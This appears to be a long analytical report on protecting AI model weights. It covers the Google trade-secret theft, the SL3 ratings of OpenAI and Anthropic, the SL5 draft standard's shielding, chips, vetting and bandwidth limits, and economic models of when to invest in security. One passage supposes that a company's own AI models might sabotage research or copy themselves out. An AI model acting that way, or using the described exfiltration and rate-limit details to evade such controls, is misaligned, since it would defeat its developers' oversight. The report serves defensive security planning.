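Google started rebuilding its defences long before it began training large models, so its AI researchers could use existing managed laptops, checks on every request and automatic key replacement. If an early start helps, Google should have an advantage over companies that had to build their products and their security at the same time.

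In the best-documented test of these security measures, Google failed to stop an engineer, Linwei Ding, from stealing its AI secrets. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the files from his personal account to his own computer. He was convicted in January 2026, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison.

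The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training AI. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Ding's Chinese company said it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as though he was working in the office.

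Google's system for checking people and devices was not designed to stop someone like Ding, who would have passed the usual checks because he was a real employee with a legitimate reason to see confidential material. Stopping him would have required separate controls that do not come with a good inherited login system, either limits on what he could copy or monitoring to detect where the files were going.

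The punishment also came too late to protect the secrets. The US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and he is appealing his conviction. Sanctions may make the files harder to exploit, but competitors will still know what was in them.

One theft does not show that Google protects its AI work badly. To compare Google with younger companies, outsiders would need to know how many people tried to steal from each and how many succeeded. The theft may also be known partly because Google's records were good enough to support a prosecution. This evidence is too thin to show whether Google's older security system gave its AI work a lasting advantage.

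### Meta and xAI

A company's plans can change what it needs to protect. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online. Meta then released the weights of several later models to the public, so it had no reason to keep those files secret, although it still had research methods, customer data and unreleased models to protect. If a company that has worked this way decides to keep a model private, it has to introduce security habits that its researchers did not previously need.

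In May 2025, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left an access key in public code on GitHub. Anyone who found it could use private models that seemed to have been adapted for Musk's other companies. About two months earlier, a security firm had warned the employee, but the key still worked. Cancelling a key takes minutes, so almost all of the delay came from nobody acting on the warning.

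In August 2025 xAI also sued a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. The lawsuit gives only xAI's side. Neither episode is strong evidence of how well xAI protects its weights, and a company of any age could leave a key in public code.

### The Financial Times rating

A Financial Times report on December 4, 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, as saying that they "are not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to.

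Rosen said that better protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. She said this would slow the companies' work on their models and impose a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She also wanted the government to share classified assessments of foreign hackers, which the companies cannot get on their own, however early they start.

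According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic replied that defending against states needs more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

The rating comes from two people familiar with the assessments, and Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report. Its accuracy also depends heavily on what the assessors could see, because a reviewer without access to internal systems may miss a control that works well or a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Anthropic's own statement in August makes the general conclusion more believable, because companies rarely exaggerate their weaknesses in public.

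Anthropic and OpenAI reached about the same level of security by different routes. Anthropic tied its protections to published thresholds from 2023, while OpenAI's staff complained for years that their warnings had little effect. If early planning did much to protect weights, Anthropic might be clearly ahead by now. But the comparison is limited because the level, SL3, covers a wide range, RAND's experts disagreed about whom it would stop, and there are no comparable public ratings from earlier years. The scale also rates only the protection of weights, while most of the complaints from OpenAI's staff were about code, documents and tools.

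### The penalty for disclosure

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare these companies. If two companies each have ten security failures in a year, and one publishes eight while the other publishes one, the more open company appears eight times worse. A company that looks harder for intruders will also find more of them. Anthropic has published its failures in detail, and OpenAI has described its pauses and their costs, while outsiders know about xAI mainly from a leaked key and a lawsuit.

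The sources have their own motives. Former employees may be bitter, though they can also speak more freely than current ones. The five people who spoke to Reuters may have worked closely together and repeated one another's views. The companies want to reassure customers, officials and investors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public. Admissions that hurt a company, such as OpenAI's remark about cost and delay, therefore deserve more weight than its general assurances.

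Outside reviewers with proper access could provide better evidence. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic has given researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, the same access to its internal systems as its employees for safety reviews. In December, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supported giving independent evaluators such access so that they can test companies' safeguards. Reviewers with this access could count the people who can reach the weights or open the main repository, and repeat the count a year later. Each reviewer would also add another insider account for the company to protect.

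## Expert assessments: protections that take years to prepare

No AI company has reached SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states, so the only evidence of how long it takes is specialists' judgements. The most detailed are in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft. It concentrates on protections that a company has to start preparing years before it needs them, because they "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

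### Who wrote the draft, and for whom

Lisa Thiergart and her co-authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. They held workshops and did research for nine months with about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, while a separate group of executives advised on obstacles. They thank OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former NSA cybersecurity director, among others, but note that being thanked does not imply agreement. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk on the draft for a July workshop, alongside one on a RAND standard for SL3.

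The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's SL5 level, with about 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It also treats a company's own AI models as possible insider threats, since a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

The main customer would be a company close to automating its AI research. According to the draft, such a company gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This makes a drastic measure such as a network with no outside connections more practical, because the model does not have to serve the company's own customers over the internet.

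### Why the slow items come first

The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would prepare the slow parts now, since six months may be enough to move staff and change access rules but not to design a chip. It would put off the most inconvenient rules until it had a model that warranted them.

In an invented example, a shielded building takes three years, suitable chips take four and vetting the staff takes one. A company that starts all three at once waits four years, and doubling the vetting budget does not shorten the wait. To switch within six months of deciding to, it must have started on the chips at least three and a half years before the decision and on the building at least two and a half years before. The draft says that such work takes years but gives no schedule for each item, which makes its target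 date hard to check.

RAND gave similar advice in 2024. It generally recommended finishing one security level before paying for the next, but said that a company that needs several levels within a few years should start early on the higher-level measures that take longest.

Starting with the slow items is also risky, because the draft leaves most ordinary controls to other standards and later versions. A company could build everything in the draft and still lose its model weights through a badly configured server.

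### Shielded buildings

Working computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with what they are doing. A spy nearby can sometimes recover secrets from either. The draft therefore calls for every room with access to protected models to follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for secret facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier that blocks radio signals, and builders must protect every opening for pipes, power and air. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Staff must enter through interlocking doors, and all equipment inside must use cables instead of wireless connections.

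The racks that hold the most sensitive machines need their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. One badly sealed opening could undo much of this reduction, so planning the openings before construction is far easier than finding and fixing them afterwards.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, says that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a data centre from the start, and that sometimes they can't be added later. It also warns that companies are building at an unprecedented rate without adequate protection against states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that, outside classified work, current standards rarely recommend enough control of emissions that can leak information. A company that follows those standards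 today may later have to shield or replace what it builds, or leave it exposed.

### Chips with the right circuits

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them. If an intruder takes over the server that houses the chip, they may be able to read the chip's memory. The draft asks for chips that shut the server out:

1. Data reach the chip encrypted.
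2. The chip withdraws the server's access to part of its memory.
3. It decrypts the data there and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the result and only then restores the server's access.

The chip also has to encrypt what it sends to other chips, reject unsigned code and resist tampering by someone who opens it. Engineers must include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a customer who asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection, but their memory isolation depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

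One weakness is that an attacker who controls the server might combine several permitted operations to leak data. A company may not have to wait for the chipmaker to address this. It could allow only larger, ready-made blocks of operations that it has already checked, although this would make its software more complicated.

Experts largely agree that this kind of hardware protection, called confidential computing, is worth having. RAND found overwhelming support for it in 2024, when it was not yet ready for production. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance for the whole field and ranked a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth. Neither was among their six most cost-effective priorities, which were all forms of guidance, planning or information sharing, most of which a company can start without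 waiting for hardware to be manufactured.

### Vetted staff and checked suppliers

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a questionnaire modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, which asks about things like debts and foreign contacts. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the shielded rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Keeping one room in use around the clock therefore takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees, before allowing for holidays. A company that starts vetting late could finish its building before enough people are cleared to enter.

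The law may cause longer delays than the interviews. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether privacy rules in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring they propose, or how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. They also doubt that a private company can check people thoroughly enough without government help, which might require new legislation. In an earlier talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearance procedures were too slow for the AI industry and that many of the industry's technical staff were not US citizens.

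The completed questionnaires would themselves be worth stealing. In 2024, Jeffrey Ladish described how Chinese state hackers had stolen 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which held such questionnaires.

Checking suppliers is slow because a company must also check its suppliers' suppliers. The draft calls for security conditions in contracts throughout the supply chain, inspections of critical parts (sometimes by X-ray), and more than one source where possible. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it. If only one company makes a part, the buyer has to help create an alternative or find another safeguard. Thiergart said in her talk that there was no time to bring the whole supply chain to the US.

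The draft also treats outside data as part of the supply chain, since an attacker could plant text in it that corrupts a model during training. It requires a separate holding area where software screens incoming data and people review whatever the software flags, though it says nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably. Starting early gives researchers more time to work on the problem but does not guarantee a solution.

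### A connection too slow for theft

Inside the isolated network, the draft places the weights in enclaves, which are separate zones for the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single building. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave, so that even an intruder whom nobody notices needs a long time to copy a model:

copying time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

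A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. An intruder who wants to hide among normal traffic may use only part of the connection:

| Outbound limit | Whole connection | One-tenth of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 5 years |

(The earlier example of 23 days assumed one megabyte per second, which is eight times as fast as one megabit per second.) *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents another method with the same goal, intended to increase the time covert copying takes from minutes or hours to days or years.

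The limit protects the weights less than the table suggests if the thief can shrink the file. A file a quarter of the size takes 46 days to copy at the lower speed. The method also works only if the weights are much larger than anything the company needs to send out.

A one-megabit-per-second connection can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text each second, more than enough for human readers. But if the company runs 10,000 AI agents in the enclave and sends out everything they write, each agent can send only about two words per second. The draft suggests placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave.

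Training in two buildings at once is harder. Sending two terabytes from one to the other every day would take an average of 185 megabits per second, 185 times the limit, so staff would have to carry the data on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this kind of training may prove infeasible.

The company therefore needs to decide which machines belong inside the boundary before it lays out its cluster and writes its training software. It can add a limiter to a finished cluster, but installing the limiter is a small part of the work, because every job that sends large amounts of data across the new boundary will slow down or stop until someone rewrites it or moves its machines.

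### Nevo's sprint and the other timetables

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks companies will not do all this alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he argues that a company suffers only part of the damage from a theft, and that companies spending heavily on security fall behind rivals that do not. He wants the White House to coordinate a national programme over two to three years. He writes that if US security depended on protecting AI from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to do it.

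Like the Task Force, Nevo wants the tools ready before anyone has to use them. He argues that developing them does not in itself slow AI progress, although engineers who work on them cannot work on something else. His programme covers software, hardware, staff and buildings. It also includes intelligence on foreign hackers, and attack exercises run by government agencies.

For buildings, Nevo proposes a feasibility study that would examine, among other things, whether existing facilities could be retrofitted. Small prototypes would follow, built to run models but not train them. If a model turned out to be dangerous only after training, it could be moved to one of these, which would make the late discovery less harmful. The government would then build full-scale centres with private partners for tens of billions of dollars. Nevo gives no completion date for these centres, so his two to three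 years should not be read as the time needed to finish an SL5 data centre.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, but only about data centres that just run trained models. It says that builders could make such centres to the SL5 standard today with proven technology. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses links that carry data in only one direction. The owner must accept fixed software, limited connections and few visitors. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and trials, but they would not suit researchers who change their code every day.

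In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started from the steps a data centre has to perform and removed everything unnecessary. They settled on a custom design with fixed software, no networking and minimal staff on site, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design "has limited upside". If they are right, a company cannot turn an ordinary research cluster into an SL5 facility by adding one safeguard after another. However, their evidence is a planning exercise, and they had no working data centres to compare.

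| Who | When | Estimate or target |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish | February 2024 | As long as five years for some of the research SL5 needs |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Companies able to adopt SL5 within three years |
| Nevo | 2025 | Two to three years of national coordination; large centres after prototypes |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | Preparations complete by 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch |
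| RAND | August 2026 | Centres that only run models can be built with existing technology |

Most of these dates fall in 2028 or 2029, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Thiergart contributed to two of them, Ladish took his figure from RAND's earlier work and said he could not judge it, and some of the dates are goals rather than forecasts.

Even the target may be too late. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the taskforce, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a special effort, SL5 will likely arrive only after AI can automate AI research. Thiergart told an audience in 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late".

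### What the experts dispute

RAND's experts disagree about the top two levels, and this affects whether SL5 is worth preparing for. If the SL3 measures already stop every attacker, a company gains little by spending years on shielded buildings. If nothing can hinder a top-priority state operation, the buildings may still stop weaker states, but not the attacker they were designed for. The full programme makes most sense if the truth is between these two views and extra barriers keep adding protection.

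RAND's experts agreed far more about ordinary hacking than about the methods of advanced states. Attacks that exploit a computer's emissions, which are a main reason for the shielding, were among the most disputed. The experts also differed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. The measures that would slow research most were the most controversial.

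Thiergart and colleagues say they have not settled how strong the racks' shielding must be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also do not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time, whether encryption can protect long-distance links from a state, or whether a company's certification of its own building provides much assurance. An architect needs some of these answers before construction starts, so companies risk building the wrong thing if they start now and missing the date if they wait for a final standard.

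### How far to trust these judgements

Experts' claims about which steps must come first are well supported. Anyone can check that a software update cannot add a missing circuit to a finished chip, or that sending two terabytes over a one-megabit-per-second connection takes 185 days. Government specialists also know from experience that building shielded rooms and vetting staff is slow, although that experience does not include AI clusters of this size.

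The experts know much less about how well the whole system would work. Nobody has attacked a complete SL5 facility for AI, and the states with the best attack methods keep them secret. RAND describes its feasibility scores as a rough centre of its experts' opinions, so they are less precise than they look. Interviews also cannot show how much more a late start costs than an early one, because no company has tried either.

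Many of the experts have a stake in the answer. The Task Force exists to promote SL5, and people who doubt the project are less likely to join its workshops. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart is the founder and chief executive of Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data centres with AI companies. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells the kind of security assessments their paper recommends. RAND gave its reviewers this disclosure and asked them to look for bias.

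The reports also share contributors. The SL5 draft thanks three experts whom RAND also thanked in 2024, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables. Bolina and Nevo are both co-authors of *AI Security Priorities*. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field, but it means that the similar conclusions of these reports do not amount to four independent confirmations.

The advice could still be right. Security staff at AI companies would have to follow these rules, so they have a reason to object to needless ones, and a sales document would be unlikely to include the draft's long list of open questions. The mock data centres could provide better evidence than more interviews. If their builders record how long each part takes and let outside teams attack the result, companies could replace some of the guesses about lead times with measurements.

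## Models and evidence: what early security costs and when waiting pays

A company that prepares years ahead for SL5 pays for shielded rooms and special chips before it knows whether it will need them. It may also slow its research in the meantime. Economists have modelled how much a company should spend on security and when. An AI developer cannot use these models to set its budget, because nobody knows the right numbers to put in, but the models help identify which numbers the decision depends on.

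### Why companies put security off

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His main example was fraud at cash machines. In the US, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and fraud eventually became widespread. American banks had much less fraud although they spent less on security.

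Anderson concluded that, in general, trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers if protection fails. He cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon. An AI company is in a similar position if a thief uses its stolen model against hospitals or power companies. The company loses some of its lead over competitors, and the victims bear the rest of the harm.

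Competition also encourages vendors to delay security. Many software products become more useful as more people adopt them, and switching is expensive for customers who have built their work around one. The first company to win a large market may therefore keep it for years. Anderson thought it perfectly rational for a vendor in such a market to decide that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security can also deter the outside developers whose programs make a product popular. Customers can rarely tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay much extra for security.

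Interviews with executives support part of this. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, found that companies spent between 3 and 12 percent of their technology budgets on security and gave little or no weight to the harm a breach might do to others. They also studied four companies that had suffered major breaches, including Target and JPMorgan Chase. Such companies raised their security spending sharply right after a breach, though it usually had little lasting effect on their share price.

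Gordon and colleagues suspect that many companies spend less on security than their own interests justify. But when a company spends more after a breach, its spending record doesn't show whether it had neglected security or had sensibly waited to learn where the danger was.

### How much to spend

The best-known model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has some information to protect and chooses how much more to spend on protecting it. It should pick the amount *z* that makes this expression as large as possible:

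[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

- *v* is the vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
- *z* is the extra spending, in dollars.
- *S(z, v)* is the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has spent *z*.
- *L* is the money a successful attack would cost the company, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.

The expected loss without extra spending is therefore *vL*. The first part of the expression is how much the spending reduces the expected loss, and the second part is the amount spent.

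Take a company with a customer database that would cost it $50 million to lose. It puts the chance of an attack at 80 percent, so *L* is $40 million, and the chance that an attack succeeds at 50 percent, so the expected loss is $20 million. Assume also that spending works according to one of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, S = v ÷ (1 + 0.2z), with *z* in millions:

| Extra spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
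|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $2 million | 36% | $14.3 million | $16.3 million |
| $5 million | 25% | $10 million | $15 million |
| $10 million | 17% | $6.7 million | $16.7 million |
| $20 million | 10% | $4 million | $24 million |

The company does best by spending $5 million, a quarter of the expected loss, and accepting a 25 percent chance that an attack succeeds. The next $5 million would reduce the expected loss by only $3.3 million.

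Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of formulas, the best amount is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov later extended this result to many more formulas. It holds whenever each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, and the proof is short. Let *r* be the share of the original risk that is left at the best level of spending, and *h* the share of the remaining risk that the last dollar removes. At that level the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so:

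h × r × vL = 1

Every earlier dollar removed at least the share *h*, so the remaining risk *r* is at most e^(−hz). Rearranging this and replacing *h* gives:

z ≤ r × ln(1/r) × vL

The quantity r × ln(1/r) is never larger than 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the value of *r*.

The limit does not hold for every way that spending can reduce risk. Suppose $10 million makes a system completely safe, and each dollar up to that point removes an equal share of the original risk. A company facing an expected loss of $10.1 million should then spend the entire $10 million. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed formulas that keep all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and still justify spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about smoothness, the figure came close to 100 percent. He credits Kjell Hausken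 with the first counterexamples, which changed more of the assumptions.

Managers should therefore not treat 37 percent as a law. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think either of the original families describes a real system. Some protections for model weights may behave more like his examples, because finding the last forgotten copy can be worth more than finding all the others.

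Gordon and Loeb also find that the most exposed information is not always the best place to spend money. In one of their numerical cases, the company should spend only if the vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. They give the example of a plan to sell a division of a company, where so many people know about the plan that watching them all would be too expensive. A research method that hundreds of employees discuss in open chat channels may be similar, at least until the company reduces the number of people who know it.

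Gordon and Loeb left out several things important to AI developers. They excluded catastrophic losses. They also assumed that every dollar spent on security helps a little, but half a shielded room keeps in almost no signals. Finally, they assumed all decisions are made at once, so their model can't be used to decide whether to buy a protection now or in two years.

### The case for waiting

In a 2003 article with William Lucyshyn, Gordon and Loeb analyzed what they called a wait-and-see approach to security spending. They treated a security purchase as a real option, meaning an investment that a company may make later but does not have to. Waiting lets the company find out whether it has a problem before it pays for a solution.

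For example, a company can spend $10 million on protection against a threat that has an even chance of being serious. A serious threat would cause $30 million of losses over the coming years, and otherwise there would be none. The expected loss is $15 million, so buying the protection now is better than never buying it. But if the company will know in a year whether the threat is serious, and expects to lose $2 million in the meantime, the expected cost of waiting is $2 million plus half of $10 million, or $7 million. That is $3 million less than buying now. Buying now would be better if the company expected to lose more than $5 million during the year.

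Böhme and Moore (2010) added an attacker who chooses where to strike. In their model, a company can protect itself against 25 kinds of attack but does not know exactly how expensive each one is for the attacker. The attacker does know, and in each round uses the cheapest attack that is still open, if it is profitable. The company can then close that route. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore compared a company that must buy all its defences at the start with one that can add more after each round:

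| Uncertainty about attackers' costs | Defences bought, if the company has only one chance | Return on that spending | Defences bought at the start, if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack | Return on that spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | 12 | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | 0 | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | 0 | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

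When uncertainty is moderate, a company that can add defences later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks, but it gets a better return because it wastes less on the wrong defences. When uncertainty is high, a company with only one chance to buy defences buys none. A company that can add them later still buys seven before the first attack, so even this model doesn't support putting off security altogether.

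Böhme and Moore illustrate the pattern with British payment cards. After banks introduced chips and PINs, fraud in British shops fell as expected, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and online purchases faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began giving customers card readers for online payments.

Two features of the model limit how far it applies to an AI company. First, each successful attack costs $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from dozens of them. An AI company whose weights are stolen in the first round learns where the weakness was, but the thief keeps the weights. Second, Böhme and Moore found that when defences need a large initial investment, as secure data centres do, a moderately uncertain company should buy more of them at the start.

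Rubinstein, Sundararajan and colleagues (2009) reached a similar conclusion under harsher assumptions about the attacker. They showed that a company that only reacts to attacks can do nearly as well as one that plans ahead, provided it learns from the whole history of attacks and doesn't concentrate all its defenses on the latest one. This result also assumes repeated attacks, so early losses matter less as the rounds go by.

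Reacting also works badly when a system has a huge number of weaknesses. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1 percent. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10 percent, ten times what his own figures imply.) AI tools now give both defenders and attackers far more testing hours. Anderson thought defenders could overcome their disadvantage by removing whole classes of bug at once, for instance with a better compiler, or by keeping the critical part of the system small. Both are much easier to do early.

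### A break-even calculation

These models leave out the main claim about retrofits, which is that the same protection costs more later. A simple calculation can include it. A company expects that it may need a protection in *T* months. Buying it now costs *B*, plus a drag of *d* for every month that the protection slows the company's work before it is needed:

cost of securing now = B + dT

If the company waits, it pays for the protection only if it turns out to need it, which has probability *p*. By then the price has risen to *k* times the original. The company also risks a theft in the meantime, with probability *q* and a loss of *L*. (Here *L* is the full loss, without the chance of an attack built in.)

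expected cost of waiting = pkB + qL

In an example with invented numbers, the protection costs $20 million and the drag costs $1 million a month for 24 months, so securing now costs $44 million. If the company waits, it faces a 10 percent chance of a theft that would cost it $200 million, which is an expected loss of $20 million.

| Assumptions about waiting | Secure now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of needing the protection; a retrofit costs three times as much | $44 million | $68 million |
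| 50% chance of needing it; a retrofit costs the same | $44 million | $30 million |
| As in the row above, but counting a loss to everyone of $1 billion | $44 million | $110 million |

Reasonable people could disagree about whether the first or second row is more realistic, and the answer reverses the decision. With an 80 percent chance of needing the protection, the two options cost the same when a retrofit costs 1.5 times the original price. With a 50 percent chance, they cost the same when it costs 2.4 times the original price. The measurements of software repair suggest multiples of one to three for many single flaws and six or seven for some design faults, but nobody has measured the multiple for an AI company's architecture or buildings.

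The calculation assumes that the protection stops every theft, which favors early security. If the protection stopped only half, securing now would cost $54 million, still less than the $68 million in the first row.

### When other people bear the loss

In the third row, a theft costs the company $200 million and other people $800 million. Early security would cost the company $44 million and waiting costs it $30 million, so it waits, although waiting costs everyone together $110 million. The company is not making a mistake or being negligent, so better information about its own risks would not change its decision. A government could change it by making the company liable for more of the loss, setting a minimum standard or paying part of the security cost. Executives surveyed by Gordon and colleagues said that cost sharing, grants and tax breaks would do the most to make them spend more.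 Executives would be expected to prefer subsidies to rules, however, and those interviewed strongly resisted new regulation.

Outsiders may also lose from early security if it delays research that would have benefited them. If their losses raise the total cost of delay from $1 million to $3 million a month, securing now costs $92 million and is still the better choice for everyone combined, but it stops being so above $3.75 million a month.

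An informal forum post, *Hot Take*, warns that better security makes it more attractive to invest and to race, because nobody would profit from training a model that anyone could steal at once. The post calls the evidence puzzling, since OpenAI raised $40 billion at a time when governments could probably have stolen its models. Investors seem to expect good returns even with imperfect security, so modest improvements probably don't affect the race much. The post leaves out misuse by thieves, one of the main reasons to protect the weights.

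### How much security slows research

It is hard to estimate how much security measures slow work each month, because companies have described the slowdown but done little to measure it. OpenAI gave no total for the delays its 2026 restrictions caused, and no leading developer has published a comparison of its research output before and after a security change.

Much of the slowdown from security probably comes from waiting. A researcher whose experiments take two days each can run ten in a month of 20 working days. If each experiment also needs a day for approval, the number falls to fewer than seven. Researchers who can work on something else while they wait lose less time, and a company can approve routine experiments in advance. But nobody can plan around the delays caused by a mistaken security alert that locks someone out of their work, or by a ban on a useful software tool. Restrictions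 on AI agents may come to slow work the most, since an agent that has to wait for a person's permission loses much of its speed.

Security restrictions may hinder safety research more than other work. Researchers who test whether a model deceives its developers, or who build systems to monitor it, often need to experiment on the strongest model available, and a company that wants to protect its weights will limit who can do that. Some of this research also produces a lot of data, and sending 100 gigabytes of recorded internal model activity over the one-megabit connection in the earlier example takes more than nine days. Analysing the data inside the protected zone avoids the delay, but then the tools must be available there, and the researcher and any outside collaborators need access. Researchers can do some of the early work on cheaper models with fewer restrictions, though these may behave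 differently from the strongest one.

Less open discussion also slows work, and the delay is even harder to see. If one team has solved a problem and isn't allowed to tell another, the second team may spend months solving it again, and nobody records that time as a security expense. The trading firms that Aschenbrenner mentioned are secretive and very profitable, but we don't know how much faster they would have worked without the secrecy. Isolated zones may also rule out some work, such as training across two buildings.

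Encrypted computing is the exception because researchers can measure its effect directly, by running the same job with and without it. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues measured how much it slows language models. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the protected mode reduced the amount of text processed per second by 4 to 8 percent, and the loss shrank as the chip handled more text at once. A company with 10,000 such chips would need roughly 400 to 900 more to do the same work.

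By contrast, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that each training step on four protected chips took eight times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case, a slowdown no company would accept for a large training run. The chips had to exchange results constantly, and they had to encrypt each message, decrypt it and check that nobody had altered it.

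Nvidia designed its next generation of chips, Blackwell, to encrypt the links between chips in hardware, and says the chips run nearly as fast with this protection as without it. If that holds for large clusters, a company that put off encrypted training for one chip generation avoided a large slowdown. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile simply because the technology improves, though the benefit here depends on Nvidia having started early.

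### The VAX security kernel

A company can also build excellent security and find that nobody needs it. During the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation developed a security kernel for its VAX computers, a small, carefully verified core that ran underneath the company's ordinary operating systems and kept users with different clearances apart. Digital designed it for class A1, the highest rating in the US government's Orange Book. That rating required a formal mathematical specification of the design.

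The kernel worked well enough for Digital to test it at customers' sites. In 1990, after almost a decade of work, the company cancelled it before selling any copies. Too few customers wanted it, and export controls would have limited sales abroad. Steve Lipner, who later helped write Microsoft's security procedure, managed the project.

In the terms of the calculation, Digital bore the full cost of early security, and the need for it never came. Its engineers had solved the technical problem that the 1972 panel thought so difficult, so the failure was commercial. An AI developer faces less of this risk because it would be protecting its own models and wouldn't have to find customers for the protection. But it could still spend years on shielded buildings for a model that a competitor then makes obsolete, or that the developer decides to release to the public.

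### What to buy early and what to defer

Rearranging the break-even calculation gives a rule. A company should secure something now if:

dT < (pk − 1)B + qL

The left side is the total drag until the protection is needed. The right side is the extra amount the company expects to pay for a retrofit, plus the expected loss from a theft in the meantime. Buying a protection early therefore makes sense if it barely slows anyone down and would be expensive to add later, or if an early theft would do great harm. A protection that greatly disrupts work but is easy to add can wait if the harm from an early theft is small.

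Even when waiting would otherwise pay, a protection may take longer to build than the warning time a company expects. The company then has to start before the warning comes or go without the protection for a while.

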